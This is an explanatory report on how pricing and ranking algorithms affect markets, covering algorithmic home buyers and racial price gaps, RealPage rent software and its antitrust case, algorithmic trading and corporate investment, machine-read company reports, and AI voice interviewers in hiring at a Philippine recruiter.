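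Some buyers use private software instead of published valuations. Amherst Residential, which buys houses to rent out, reported that its system assessed about 500 new listings a day and gave its staff a ranked list each morning. Such companies need property records that a computer can read. In Georgia, North Carolina, South Carolina and Tennessee, counties moved their paper records into online databases at different times. *The Market Effects of Algorithms* (Raymond, 2025) used these differences in timing as a natural experiment, with data on 6.7 million sales in 400 counties between 2009 and 2021.

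Investors who used algorithms bought almost no homes in a county before it put its records online. Within three years of that change, they were making about 2 percent of all purchases. Raymond identified 35 such companies from their public statements and their technical staff. They bought homes whose records were online but very few nearby homes whose records the county had not yet scanned. A local boom would have attracted them to both, so it probably does not explain their arrival.

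Before the records went online, Black or Hispanic owners sold their homes for about 5.8 percent (roughly $12,000) less than white owners got for similar homes in the same small neighbourhood. Afterwards, the gap was 3.2 percent.

The companies' own purchases cannot account for this. They paid about the same for similar homes whatever the seller's race, but they bought only about 4 percent of the homes that minority owners sold. If nobody else had changed what they paid, the average penalty would have fallen by about

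0.04 × 5.8 ≈ 0.2 percentage points

Raymond found that the penalty fell by 2.6 percentage points. About 80 percent of that fall came from people buying homes to live in, among whom the penalty shrank from 5.5 to 3.3 percent. Among investors who relied on their own judgement, it fell further, from 8.9 to 1.9 percent, but they bought far fewer homes.

Raymond's main explanation is competition. Suppose a couple would have paid $188,000 for a Black owner's home when similar homes nearby sell for $200,000. A company's software values the home at $200,000, and its staff offer $195,000. The couple raise their offer to $196,000 and get the house. The software has raised the price by $8,000 through two human decisions, the staff's offer and the couple's higher one. County records show an ordinary sale to the couple, who may not know that software was involved.

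Another possibility is that the companies paid more for some homes and agents then used those sales to price others, much as the Zestimate uses comparable homes. In that case, minority owners of homes whose records were not yet online should have benefited too. The penalty shrank mainly for homes with online records, which supports the competition explanation. But Raymond had to infer which homes attracted the companies' bids from whether their records were online. Among investors who relied on their own judgement, the estimates fit the comparable-sales explanation better, but they were too imprecise to settle the question.

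The companies might also have been overpaying for homes with defects that the records missed. When Raymond accounted for photographs of the homes, the original penalty fell only slightly, from 5.9 to 5.1 percent in the sales that had pictures. If the companies had been overpaying, they would also have earned less on homes they bought from minority owners than on others, but they did not. Both results suggest that buyers had previously undervalued minority owners' homes.

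In counties where no such company arrived, putting records online did not significantly change the penalty. This suggests that the records alone were not responsible, although the companies chose where to buy and may have avoided weaker markets. The evidence comes from four southeastern states, mostly in the 2010s, so the effect could differ elsewhere.

Racial differences in prices shrank, but buyers paid more. Average prices rose by about 5 percent for homes sold by minority owners and 2 percent for those sold by white owners. Prices also rose, by about 7 percent, for some homes that the companies rarely bought. These homes sold for much more than a computer model predicted, probably because they had good features that the records left out. Investors who relied on their own judgement bought about 25 percent more of them.

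### Zillow Offers

Zillow's own business, Zillow Offers, also used computed valuations to buy homes, which it then resold. Zillow wound down the business in 2021 after substantial losses.

*Estimated Dynamic Equilibrium Model* (2026), a theoretical paper on supply and demand, describes a problem that may have contributed. A home usually goes to the buyer who values it most. If three people think a home is worth $385,000, $400,000 and $415,000, and each offers that amount, it sells for $415,000. A model trained on past sales therefore estimates what the most enthusiastic buyer would pay rather than what a typical buyer thinks the home is worth. If a company then makes offers at that level across a city, it can push up sale prices, which are then used to train the model further.

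This does not fully explain the losses, because a company that resells a home also sells to the highest bidder. If three similar buyers turn up again, it gets its $415,000 back, less its costs. It loses much more if only the first two turn up, or if the market has cooled. The paper lists a change in the housing market, operational pricing mistakes and limits on capital as other possible causes, but does not try to determine which was responsible.

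Because owners can refuse low offers, a company can also overpay when its model is right on average. Suppose two homes are each worth $400,000, and a company offers $420,000 for one and $380,000 for the other. If only the first owner accepts, the average offer is correct, but the company pays $20,000 too much for the only home it buys. Owners also know about damp cellars and noisy neighbours that a database may not include, so they are most likely to accept when the offer is too high. To work out how much of Zillow's loss came from its model, an analyst would need records of every offer, including refused ones, showing the home's computed value, any change staff made before the offer went out, and the owner's answer.

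## Do recommended rents raise rents when landlords may refuse them?

The logs of rent-setting software provide the kind of record for apartment rents that an analyst would want from Zillow Offers. RealPage, a Texas company, sells most of this software in the United States, with at least 80 percent of the market by its own estimate.

In August 2024 the US government sued RealPage. It later added six large landlords to the case and accused them of sharing private data through RealPage's software to align their rents. Much of what outsiders know about the software comes from the amended complaint, which takes up most of the Department of Justice's official notice, *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025). The complaint's claims are allegations, and government lawyers chose its quotations. RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025, before a trial could test the claims.

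### How the software arrives at a rent

RealPage has sold three programs: YieldStar, its successor AI Revenue Management (AIRM), and Lease Rent Options (LRO), which it bought in 2017. AIRM shares much of YieldStar's code. LRO works differently, and its users type in their rivals' rents themselves each week. The steps below are those the Department of Justice attributed to YieldStar and AIRM, but the numbers are invented.

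Landlords group similar apartments in a building into floor plans, such as all the two-bedroom apartments of one size, and RealPage's software computes a rent for each floor plan every night. It first picks peer buildings, which are nearby and have had similar floor plans and rents. It has data on what tenants in many of those buildings pay after discounts, because their landlords have agreed to share their leases with RealPage. Listing websites don't show these discounted rents or anything about renewals.

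The software computes a market range from the peers' leases. If the range runs from $1,600 to $2,000, the $1,800 floor plan is in the middle. According to the Department, the software never recommends a rent below the bottom of the range but may recommend one above the top.

Next, the system forecasts how many leases the building should sign and compares the forecast with actual leasing. If the two differ, it recommends a new rent. Even when leasing is on track, the recommended rent follows the market range. If the range rises to between $1,640 and $2,060, its middle becomes $1,850, so the floor plan's rent has to rise by $50 to stay in the middle, although nothing in the building has changed.

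The software bases its recommended rent on a response curve, an estimate of how many leases the landlord would sign at each rent. If the landlord needs eight leases and the curve predicts eight at $1,850 but only seven at $1,875, the software recommends $1,850.

Once new tenants sign at $1,850, their leases can enter the market ranges of neighbouring buildings, creating a feedback loop. A RealPage executive who looked at groups of peer buildings on YieldStar in 2020 found their trends "eerily similar". This is weak evidence for the loop, because neighbouring buildings would follow similar trends even without the software.

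In public answers quoted in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026), however, RealPage wrote that a building's own supply and demand matter much more than a competitor's rents. It said that the pooled data help determine how sensitive tenants are to price, and so how large a price change should be. Under that approach, rivals' data still affect the size of every increase.

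### The property manager's morning

RealPage asked property managers to review new rent recommendations by 9:30 each morning. A manager could accept a recommendation, keep the previous day's rent or enter another figure. The Department of Justice alleged that RealPage made accepting much easier than the alternatives. Managers could accept several recommendations at once, but had to refuse them one by one and write a business reason for each. RealPage wanted a reason that the model could not take into account, such as renovations in the building, and did not count a simple preference for another rent.

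When a property manager rejects a recommended rent, a RealPage pricing advisor reads her reasons, unless the landlord has its own RealPage-certified staff. The advisor takes the dispute to her regional manager, who is usually her boss, if he disagrees with her or if she wants to cut a rent that the model would raise. A manager with six floor plans can therefore accept all the recommendations at once, or write six explanations and perhaps defend them to her boss.

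Many landlords didn't need anyone to review the recommended rents each day, because the programs can accept them automatically, with default limits of 3 percent a day and 8 percent a week. The $50 increase in the example is 2.8 percent, so it could take effect without anyone's approval. Another setting applies larger changes up to the limit. If the software recommends a 5 percent increase and the landlord's daily limit is 4 percent, the rent rises by 4 percent.

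Landlords could change these limits or switch automatic acceptance off. RealPage's training material described a long-term aim of getting clients to accept all recommendations automatically. The company also taught advisors to persuade reluctant landlords to turn the feature on with limits of 0 percent, at which it accepts no changes. The advisors could then try to widen the limits.

The software also influences rents after a manager refuses its floor-plan recommendation. It uses the rent she enters instead to compute prices for individual apartments and lease lengths. If too many leases would end in the same month next year, it raises the price of a 12-month lease to steer tenants towards 11 or 13 months. According to the Department, this feature can raise a price but never lower one, and it also uses data on rivals' expiring leases if the landlord chooses a certain setting. With that setting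 on, a manager could override every recommendation and still charge rents that depend partly on her rivals' private data.

### What does an acceptance rate of 40 to 50 percent mean?

RealPage counts a recommendation as accepted if the final rent for the floor plan is within 1 percent of it. By that definition, landlords accepted an average of 40 to 50 percent of recommendations for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023. The government also used bands wider than 1 percent, and the last column applies each band to the $1,850 recommendation.

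| Distance from the recommendation | Share of final rents | Range around $1,850 |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 percent | 40 to 50 percent | $1,831.50 to $1,868.50 |
| Within 2.5 percent | Nearly 60 percent | $1,803.75 to $1,896.25 |
| Within 5 percent | Over 85 percent | $1,757.50 to $1,942.50 |

RealPage emphasises that landlords may follow, modify or ignore its recommendations, and its own count supports this, showing that managers departed from at least half of them. The government replied that this count misses partial acceptance, such as when a manager moved 60 percent of the way to the recommended rent. One RealPage employee also thought that the gap between the recommended rent and the manager's rent measured influence better than whether the manager accepted the recommendation. Calder-Wang and Kim cite a news report that managers accept 80 to 90 percent of recommendations, which seems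 more consistent with the 5 percent band than with RealPage's definition of acceptance.

However, a refusal can count as agreement under the wider bands. If the manager rejects the increase to $1,850 and keeps the rent at $1,800, her price is 2.7 percent below the recommendation, which is within the 5 percent band. Even under RealPage's narrow definition, if the software recommends $1,815 and she keeps the rent at $1,800, the difference is 0.8 percent and the recommendation counts as accepted. The default limits on automatic acceptance suggest that most recommended changes are small, so this could happen often.

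The acceptance rate can also hide a large cumulative effect. Suppose the rent is $1,800 and the software recommends a 1.5 percent increase on each of ten mornings. If the manager accepts five and rejects five, her acceptance rate is 50 percent, but the rent rises to about $1,939.

An override doesn't necessarily help the tenant, either. At an online meeting of YieldStar users in May 2021, one landlord complained that the model had been too slow to respond at about a third of the properties under discussion, and was charging more than the model recommended.

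Nobody can calculate an effect on rents from these percentages without knowing what the managers would have charged on their own. The complaint cites one landlord's report that it began raising rents within a week of adopting YieldStar, had raised them by more than 25 percent within eleven months, and had brought its competitors' rents up too. RealPage's staff thought this was a great case study, but it is one satisfied customer's account, with no comparison to buildings that didn't use the software.

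### Rents with and without the software

Calder-Wang and Kim made that comparison. Their data contain the rents landlords asked for after they had accepted or overridden the recommendations, so the result does not depend on how acceptance is defined. The data cover annual rents and occupancy rates from 2005 to 2019, and by the end they include 37,216 buildings in 50 metropolitan areas. Calder-Wang and Kim used conference surveys, press releases and social media to work out which management companies used which program. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings and all of the 20 largest management companies used pricing software.

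The economists considered two ways the software could affect rents. It might help landlords respond faster to the market. In a recession, a landlord without it may keep asking for last year's rent while apartments stand empty, and in a boom she may charge too little. Alternatively, the software might lead its users to set rents as if they were one company. Either effect would lead users to charge more than other landlords in a boom, but only faster responses would lead them to charge less in a recession.

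| Year | Asking rents compared with similar buildings without the software | Occupancy difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3.7% lower | 0.4 higher |
| 2012 | 0.7% higher | 0.5 lower |
| 2015 | 2.7% higher | 0.7 lower |
| 2018 | 2.0% higher | 0.5 lower |

The lower rents in 2009 are good evidence that the software helped landlords respond to falling demand. The evidence that this filled more apartments is weaker, because the 0.4-point gain in occupancy is smaller than its standard error. An older statistical method gives a smaller gain that is statistically significant.

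Landlords who bought the software had buildings that were about 15 years newer on average, and more often luxurious, than those of landlords who did not. The economists therefore compared buildings of similar quality in the same metropolitan area, and found no sign that their rents had been diverging before some landlords adopted the software.

They also used a management company's exposure to the software in other cities to predict whether the company would adopt it locally. This produced the same pattern in rents, but with a fall of about 16 percent in 2009. A fall that large is hard to believe, which suggests the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

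The 2009 result seems to contradict the government's allegation that the software resists rent cuts in weak markets, but they could both be right. In 2023, for example, a landlord complained that AIRM was recommending increases at a building with too many vacancies while its peers were cutting rents. Only 6 percent of the buildings in the data used any pricing software in 2009, and the data end before RealPage launched AIRM in 2020, so they can't show how AIRM behaved in a downturn.

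### Separate profits or joint profits?

An example shows how rents can rise when landlords price as one company. Suppose a building has 100 apartments that each rent for $1,800 a month and cost $1,250 a month to provide. Its monthly profit is 100 × $550 = $55,000. If the owner raises the rent by $50 and nine tenants leave, the profit falls to 91 × $600 = $54,600. An owner who cares only about this building would therefore not raise the rent.

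If two of those nine tenants move to another building that uses the same software and also earns $550 per apartment, that building gains $1,100. Together, the two owners are then $700 better off. Software designed to maximise their joint profit would recommend the increase.

The example is close to what Calder-Wang and Kim estimated for ten cities. By their estimates, a building that raises rent by 1 percent loses about 3.3 percent of its tenants, and about a fifth of them move to another apartment building in the data. But not all of those buildings use the same software, so the gain from joint pricing is usually smaller than in the example.

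The economists first checked whether users charged more where the same software was more common. In census tracts where YieldStar's share was 10 percentage points higher, its users charged about 0.4 percent more and had 0.4 percentage points lower occupancy. The figures for LRO were about 0.7 percent and 0.6 percentage points. If the software were helping landlords respond faster to the market, rents and occupancy should have moved in the same direction. Joint pricing fits the pattern better, but higher costs in those neighbourhoods could also explain it.

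Their main test therefore had to infer costs, which they could not observe. They calculated the markup a landlord would charge under each theory and subtracted it from the actual rent to find the implied cost. If an apartment rents for $1,800 and its markup should be $550 under separate pricing and $575 under joint pricing, the implied costs are $1,250 and $1,225. They then checked whether these implied costs were related to the competition a building faced. Having many similar buildings nearby should reduce a building's markup but not change its operating costs, so the theory whose implied costs are less closely related to competition fits better.

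Calder-Wang and Kim found that joint pricing fit the data from 2009 to 2017 significantly better than separate pricing, both among users of YieldStar and among users of LRO. They found no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups. Their test only compares theories, so the better-fitting one may still be inaccurate, and they stress that they did not detect any act of coordination.

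LRO's users also appeared to price jointly, even though LRO relied mainly on rents that they entered themselves, often from public websites. If the test is right, the government's explanation, which rests on YieldStar's pool of private leases, is incomplete.

Landlords were also talking to each other directly. The Department of Justice described calls between competitors, shared online documents and meetings of RealPage's customers. At a meeting in May 2021, representatives of fifteen landlords told one another their plans for renewal increases and discounts. LRO users met separately from YieldStar and AIRM users, so the meetings could in principle make users of the same program look coordinated even if the program itself was harmless. But the exchanges the Department described in detail happened from 2018 onwards, mostly during the pandemic, and the test covers the years up to 2017.

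Software can also push rents too high without anyone intending it. Suppose demand rises in a city, so rents go up and buildings stay full. A program that doesn't account for the rise in demand may underestimate how many tenants higher rents would drive away, and recommend further increases. Calder-Wang and Kim list this error as one possibility, along with algorithms that learn to coordinate and code written to maximize landlords' joint profits. Without access to the code, they could not tell which was responsible.

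### Is the cost $25 or $53 a month?

In the paper, dated 18 February 2026, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated that joint pricing added an average of $24.90 a month to rents in buildings that used the software in 2019. That is 1.4 percent of the average rent of $1,798. Six days later, in slides for a conference at the Federal Trade Commission, they put the increase at $53.

The paper's $25 figure assumes that YieldStar users coordinated only with each other, and that LRO users did the same. Its $53.10 figure assumes that all of RealPage's customers coordinated after it bought LRO. Calder-Wang and Kim give the higher figure in their slides' summary of results without stating that assumption.

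The lower figure has better support. RealPage said in 2024 that LRO and the other two programs had no access to each other's databases. For 2018 and 2019, the test did not significantly favour full coordination among all the company's customers over separate pricing, although it did favour partial coordination. The $53 is better read as an estimate of what full coordination across the merged company would have cost.

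The paper multiplies the $25 by 4.2 million apartments to get about $105 million a month, which it converts to $1.5 billion a year, although twelve months at that rate come to about $1.26 billion. The economists consider their estimate a lower bound because other landlords probably raised their rents when competitors did. But the estimate depends on their model of what tenants will pay, and it leaves out the benefit to tenants when the software cuts rents in a recession.

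In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers had estimated the cost at $70 a month for each apartment priced with such software. That is almost three times the $25 estimate, which suggests how much these figures depend on assumptions about who coordinates with whom.

### German petrol stations

Petrol stations change prices much more often than landlords do, so people have less opportunity to review each change. Stephanie Assad and three co-authors studied German stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). They had no list of the stations that had adopted pricing software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices.

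According to Calder-Wang and Kim's summary of the results, prices rose after adoption in local markets with two stations but not in markets with only one. If the software had only been better at finding the most profitable price, a station without competitors should have been able to raise its price too. The difference suggests that the software weakened competition between stations.

The German study shows that software can reduce competition without people approving each price, and the rent study suggests that it can do so even when people may refuse its recommendations. But the two studies don't show how much difference human review makes, because petrol and apartments differ in too many other ways. A landlord could test this by switching off automatic acceptance and the requirement to explain refusals in randomly chosen buildings.

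### What the settlement changes

Under the proposed settlement, RealPage must stop using competitors' private information when its software computes rents, remove features that limit price decreases, and avoid discussions based on private data at its customers' meetings. The Department of Justice added that RealPage must ensure certain features do not help competing landlords align their prices. Greystar, the largest apartment manager in the country, had agreed in August 2025 not to use rent-setting software that relies on competitors' sensitive data.

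These terms mostly affect the rent that the program recommends to the manager. The program may recommend lower rents without rivals' private lease data, and a manager who accepts its recommendations out of habit would then charge less. But the LRO result suggests that users of the same program can end up pricing jointly without pooled data, so removing the data may not remove the whole effect.

Despite the settlement, lawsuits by state attorneys general and cases against other software companies, such as Yardi, were still under way in February 2026. In October 2025, New York passed a law against using software to coordinate rents, and California passed a broader law on shared pricing algorithms.

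## Does automated trading change what companies do?

A company usually receives no money when its shares change hands, because one investor is selling to another. The share price can still affect what the company does. *The Real Effects of Financial Markets* (Bond, Edmans and Goldstein, 2012) reviewed research on two ways this happens. Managers may learn from the price when deciding what to build or buy, and their pay often depends on the price. The review set aside the more obvious case, in which a company sells new shares to pay for a factory and has to sell more of them when the price is low.

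Programs now do much of the trading that sets share prices. If they change what a manager can learn from those prices, they can affect her company's investments even though she never sees their output.

### What a manager can learn from the price

A manager can learn from her company's share price even though she knows more about the company than almost any investor does. Bond and colleagues point out that the price combines what many investors know, which may include something useful that she doesn't know, such as where demand is heading. Suppose she announces a bid for another company and her own company's shares fall 8 percent. She may decide that investors have spotted a problem her advisers missed, and withdraw the bid. Their review cites research by Luo, who found that companies were much more likely to cancel a bid after a poor market reaction if they could still back out and investors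 plausibly knew something the manager did not.

Morck, Shleifer and Vishny concluded in 1990 that the stock market was something of a sideshow. After they accounted for a company's sales and cash flow, its share returns explained little more about its investment. Bond and colleagues compare a manager watching the share price to an airline pilot watching the instruments. The pilot can usually see where the plane is going, but occasionally avoids a crash because of the instruments.

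High share prices and high investment can also go together because a company has good prospects. Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang avoided this problem in *The Real Effects of Financial Markets*, a study of takeovers with the same main title as the review. They looked at mutual funds that had to sell shares because their investors wanted their money back. Those sales lowered prices for reasons unrelated to the companies. A fall in valuation from the top quarter of companies to the bottom quarter raised the chance of a takeover by 7 percentage points, when the average chance was 6 percent. This is good evidence that a share price can by itself change a company's future, although here other companies made the decision.

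A more accurate share price doesn't necessarily give a manager new information. Suppose a program reads a company's profit figures and moves the share price within a millisecond. The price now reflects the company's value better, but the manager already knew the profits. Bond and colleagues therefore distinguish between how well a price forecasts a company's value and how much it reveals of what decision makers need to know.

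### Why investors might do less research

Suppose an investor spends $300,000 on research and concludes that a share trading at $20 is worth $21. She buys 500,000 shares at an average of $20.10 and gains $450,000, or $150,000 after paying for the research. Now suppose trading programs detect her first purchases and buy ahead of her, so that she pays an average of $20.50. She gains only $250,000, which is less than the research cost. She may not do such research next time, and if so, the share price will not reflect what she would have discovered.

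Weller (2018), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, looked for this effect in the weeks before companies announced their earnings. His price jump ratio divides a share's return around the announcement by its total return over roughly the month up to and including it. If a share rises 4 percent beforehand and 6 percent around the announcement, the ratio is about 0.6. If investors had worked out more of the news in advance, the share might have risen 7 percent and then 3 percent, for a ratio of about 0.3.

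Across 54,879 stock-quarters, prices contained 9 to 13 percent less information before announcements for each standard deviation increase in algorithmic trading. Since programs may prefer shares that few people research, Weller used earlier share prices to predict how much algorithmic trading a share would attract. Programs trade more when the smallest allowed price step, normally one cent, is a small fraction of the share price, as it is for expensive shares. But companies with expensive shares may differ from others in ways that also affect how much research investors do.

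Other evidence suggests that programs make prices more accurate. *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, 2014) examines high-frequency traders, the kind of firm whose programs passed futures back and forth in the 2010 flash crash. These firms generally bought before lasting price rises, sold before lasting falls, and traded against temporary pricing errors. According to the summary of a research talk at Imperial College London, high-frequency traders account for 60 to 80 percent of price discovery, the process by which information enters prices.

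This is consistent with Weller's result. High-frequency traders' trades predicted price changes only seconds ahead, while Weller measured how much information prices contained up to a month before an announcement. Trading programs could spread existing information faster while giving people less reason to look for new information.

### The tick-size pilot

Congress wanted to know whether a larger tick size, the minimum step between prices, would encourage firms to make markets in smaller companies' shares. From October 2016 to September 2018, the SEC raised the tick size from one cent to five for 1,200 companies chosen at random from a list of 2,399. The rest kept the one-cent tick.

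A larger tick makes it more expensive for a program to jump ahead of an investor. If she offers $20.00 for a share, a program can outbid her by one cent under the old rule but must bid five cents more under the new one. Lee and Watts (2018), in *Tick Size Tolls*, found that algorithmic trading fell by about 11 percent in the shares with the larger tick. Investors also looked up more of those companies' filings on EDGAR, the SEC's public website, in the days before earnings announcements. Price jump ratios fell, and returns before the announcements predicted the earnings better. These results support Weller's conclusion, and the random choice of companies deals with the main objection to his method.

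Ye, Zheng and Zhu, in *The Effect of Tick Size on Managerial Learning from Stock Prices*, then asked whether managers responded. They compared 766 companies that had the larger tick with 750 that did not, over two financial years before the pilot and two that began during it. They measured how closely next year's investment, including research and development, followed Tobin's q:

q = (market value of shares + book value of assets − book value of shares) ÷ book value of assets

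For a company with $100 million of assets on its books, a rise of 1 in q means its shares are worth $100 million more. Before the pilot, among the companies that later got the larger tick, such a rise was followed by about $1.42 million of extra investment the next year. During the pilot, that figure rose by $0.82 million relative to the comparison group, an increase of 58 percent. Even with this increase, investment rose by only about two cents for each extra dollar of market value.

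Managers' responses to cash flow did not change, so the companies had not simply become quicker to invest when business was good. The effect was concentrated in companies where algorithmic trading fell most and in those where EDGAR searches rose most. It also appeared mainly in fast-growing companies and those whose earnings moved with the wider economy, where outside investors are more likely to know something useful. But the SEC did not randomly choose which companies would lose the most algorithmic trading, so these comparisons could reflect other differences between the companies.

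Ye and colleagues also looked for more direct evidence that managers were learning. They collected 749 public forecasts of capital spending from 233 companies and checked whether spending departed from the forecast in the direction of the market's reaction to it. The link was stronger under the larger tick, but the result was significant only at the 10 percent level.

The experiment randomised the tick size, not algorithmic trading. The larger tick also widened the gap between buying and selling prices and reduced trading volume by about 18 percent. Ye and colleagues tested several explanations other than learning, including easier access to finance and closer monitoring by shareholders, and none accounted for the result. It seems fairly safe to say that the larger tick made investment more responsive to share prices in small and medium-sized companies. It is reasonable to infer that it did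 so by holding back trading programs, but this is less certain.

### Do other studies agree?

Yan (2019), in a doctoral thesis, also found that algorithmic trading made investment less responsive to share prices, and that companies performed worse after periods of heavy algorithmic trading. Aliyev, Huseynov and Rzayev (2022), in *Algorithmic Trading and Investment-to-Price Sensitivity*, found that it made investment more responsive overall. In their account, algorithmic trading encouraged investors to produce new information, which helped managers make better investments.

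*The good and evil of algos* (2025), the later version of their work, suggests one reason for the disagreement. It separates programs that post prices at which others can trade from programs that trade at prices already on offer. Programs that post prices make trading cheaper for investors who have done research, and they increased managers' learning. Programs that take offers can get to a good price before those investors do, and they reduced managers' learning. However, Brogaard and colleagues had found that high-frequency traders made prices more accurate in the short term mainly by taking offers. The same orders may therefore help prices absorb old news while discouraging investors from looking for new information.

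Algorithmic trading may also affect companies through managers' pay. Bilinski, Karamanou and colleagues (2022) used the same pilot and concluded that algorithmic trading increased the number and quality of companies' patents. They argued that it helped share prices reflect the value of innovation, so managers whose pay depended on the share price had more reason to spend on innovation. The effect was stronger where pay was more closely linked to the share price. This can be consistent with the findings of Ye and colleagues, who measured how closely investment followed prices, not how much companies invented. But research often takes years to produce a patent, so the two-year pilot was a short test of the effect.

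The larger tick also reduced how much money some companies could raise by selling new shares. *The Price Effects of Liquidity Shocks* (Albuquerque, Song and Yao, 2019) found that the larger tick lowered share prices by 1.75 to 3.2 percent among companies whose shares had been cheap to trade. At those lower prices, a share sale that would have raised $50 million would raise $0.9 million to $1.6 million less. Managers might learn more from the share price but have less money to invest.

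### Writing reports for software

Investors' programs also read company reports. Automated downloads of annual and quarterly reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, according to *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a summary from the NBER, an American economic research organisation. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (2023), Cao, Jiang and colleagues used these downloads to measure how much machines read each company's reports. A downloaded report may not be used for trading, so they also measured the share of each company owned by investors equipped with AI.

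Companies with more machine readers made their reports easier for software to process and also changed their wording. In 2011 two finance professors, Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald, published a list of words that are negative in financial writing. Investors could use it to program a simple test of a report's tone, and companies could see which words would count against them. If "loss" is on such a list, the program would rate "a loss of $5 million" as more negative than "net income of minus $5 million", although the two mean the same thing.

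To estimate the effect of machine readership, Cao and colleagues compared changes at companies with many machine readers and companies with few. Suppose listed negative words made up 1.8 percent of the text in both groups before 2011, then fell to 1.5 percent in the first group and 1.7 percent in the second. The estimated effect would be the difference between the two falls, a reduction of 0.2 percentage points. In the actual results, measured negativity also fell more at companies with many machine readers. Audio software rated managers' speech at those companies as more positive and excited.

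The timing suggests that companies were writing for software, but doesn't prove it. Widely traded companies probably attract more machine readers. They may also have had better lawyers and publicity advisers, who could have learned about the list and worried about human readers. Or they may have recovered faster from the 2008 financial crisis and had less bad news to report.

The published version of the study added a test using BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT processes each word in the context of the words around it, so a company can't rely on swapping a few listed words to improve its score. Cao and colleagues again attributed a fall in measured negativity to machine readership. A similar pattern after two events makes coincidence less likely, though the objection about which companies attract machine readers remains.

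This can create a feedback loop if investors train their next programs on the rewritten reports. Cao and colleagues warn that manipulation and collusion could result. However, less negative wording does not itself change what a company builds, and it could affect the company's investments only through its share price.

### Paying to be faster

Automated trading directly changed what trading firms invested in. Futures on the S&P 500 trade in Chicago, while the main share exchanges' computers are in New Jersey. In 2010 Spread Networks opened a straighter fibre-optic cable between the two for about $300 million, cutting a signal's round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Within a few years, microwave links had reduced it to under 9, because signals travel faster through air than through glass. Firms that had paid for the cable had to pay again to keep up.

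The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim argued in 2015 that this race was wasteful. When futures rise in Chicago, a fund that tracks the same index in New Jersey is briefly too cheap. The first program to arrive buys it from a market maker who has not yet updated his price. A $1,000 opportunity is worth about the same whether the winner takes 13 milliseconds or 9. Each firm has a reason to spend money on beating the others, but the spending does not increase the total profit available. Market makers recover their losses by charging all investors slightly more to trade.

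Eric Budish and his coauthors proposed that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and fill them together at one price. Being a millisecond faster would then rarely matter. In a letter to the CFTC, Budish added that firms would no longer have a reason to make their code less reliable to gain speed, and that small flash crashes would probably become less common.

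Defenders of fast trading reply that competition on speed keeps prices consistent across markets and helps market makers offer better prices, because they can update their quotes before losing money. The findings of Brogaard and colleagues support the claim that fast trading makes prices more accurate. But auctions every tenth of a second would delay new information so briefly that a manager deciding whether to build a factory would not notice. The stronger objection is that investors might keep trading on exchanges that fill orders continuously, leaving too few orders for the auctions to work well.

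## Who gets hired when software ranks the applicants?

PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company, hires customer service workers in the Philippines for large American and European firms. It received 70,884 applications in three months of 2025. The company uses software in most stages of an application, but a recruiter decides whether to offer the job.

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes the stages of hiring. Someone who applies online fills in a form, and a program gives the form an "engagement score" that rises with the amount of detail. Applicants below a certain score go no further. Another program assigns the rest to recruiters in turn. A recruiter interviews each applicant for 10 to 20 minutes, following a guide with up to 14 topics, and the applicant then takes a standardised test of English and reasoning. A recruiter reviews the interview and the test results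 and decides whether to make an offer. The applicant can still turn the job down, and the client firm makes its own checks before the work begins.

The engagement score can therefore end an application before any recruiter has spoken to the applicant, while the test score is only something for the recruiter to consider. A ranking can also end applications without anyone formally rejecting them. If 400 people apply and a recruiter reads only the top 40 applications, the other 360 people have lost their chance. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21 percent of companies rejected applicants without human review, but that figure may not cover cases where no recruiter got around to reading an application.

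### AI interviewers and human recruiters

Jabarian and Henkel ran a randomised trial at PSG that changed only the interview. Of the 67,056 eligible applications, 40,103 went to an AI voice agent, which spoke to applicants by phone and asked questions from the recruiters' guide. Human recruiters interviewed 13,557, and the remaining applicants could choose between the two. The voice agent told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a person would make the decision.

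Recruiters offered jobs to 9.73 percent of the applicants assigned to an AI interviewer and 8.70 percent of those assigned to a human one. Applicants in the AI group were also 18 percent more likely to start a job and 17 percent more likely to still have it a month later. When Jabarian and Henkel asked 173 of the company's recruiters to guess the results, only 15 percent expected the AI interviews to lead to more offers.

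The transcripts suggest one reason is that the AI covered more of the required topics on average, and applicants more often spoke in ways that had predicted an offer in the human interviews. Recruiters gave the AI's interviews better marks, mostly by rating applicants as medium instead of low. They also relied less on those marks, and more on the language test, than after their own interviews.

There is no sign that the additional hires turned out badly, as they should have if the AI had simply made weak applicants sound better. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those the AI had interviewed were 6 percent more likely to start work and 6 percent more likely to stay for a month, though a month is a short test even in an industry where workers leave quickly. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

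It is hard to tell whether the gain came from the AI or from having someone other than the interviewer judge the interview. Recruiters judged the interviews they conducted themselves, but they had taken no part in the AI's interviews that they judged. Judging recordings of one another's interviews might also have changed their decisions, but the trial had no group that did this.

The AI interviews also had drawbacks. About 5 percent of applicants ended the call because they did not want to talk to an AI, and 7 percent of the interviews had technical problems. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI interviews. Still, 78 percent of applicants given a choice picked the AI, and they tended to have lower test scores than those who picked a person. After the study ended, Jabarian accepted an unpaid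 advisory position at PSG, which had supplied the data but had no role in the analysis.

### A score that managers could overrule

At PSG, a recruiter assessed the evidence that software had gathered. Other companies buy software that also rates the applicants. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that started using a job test for low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or answering calls. Applicants filled in an online questionnaire about their skills, personality and likely behaviour at work. An algorithm then rated them green, yellow or red, using the answers that had best predicted the performance of earlier workers. The companies encouraged managers to consider the rating but let them hire whom they liked.

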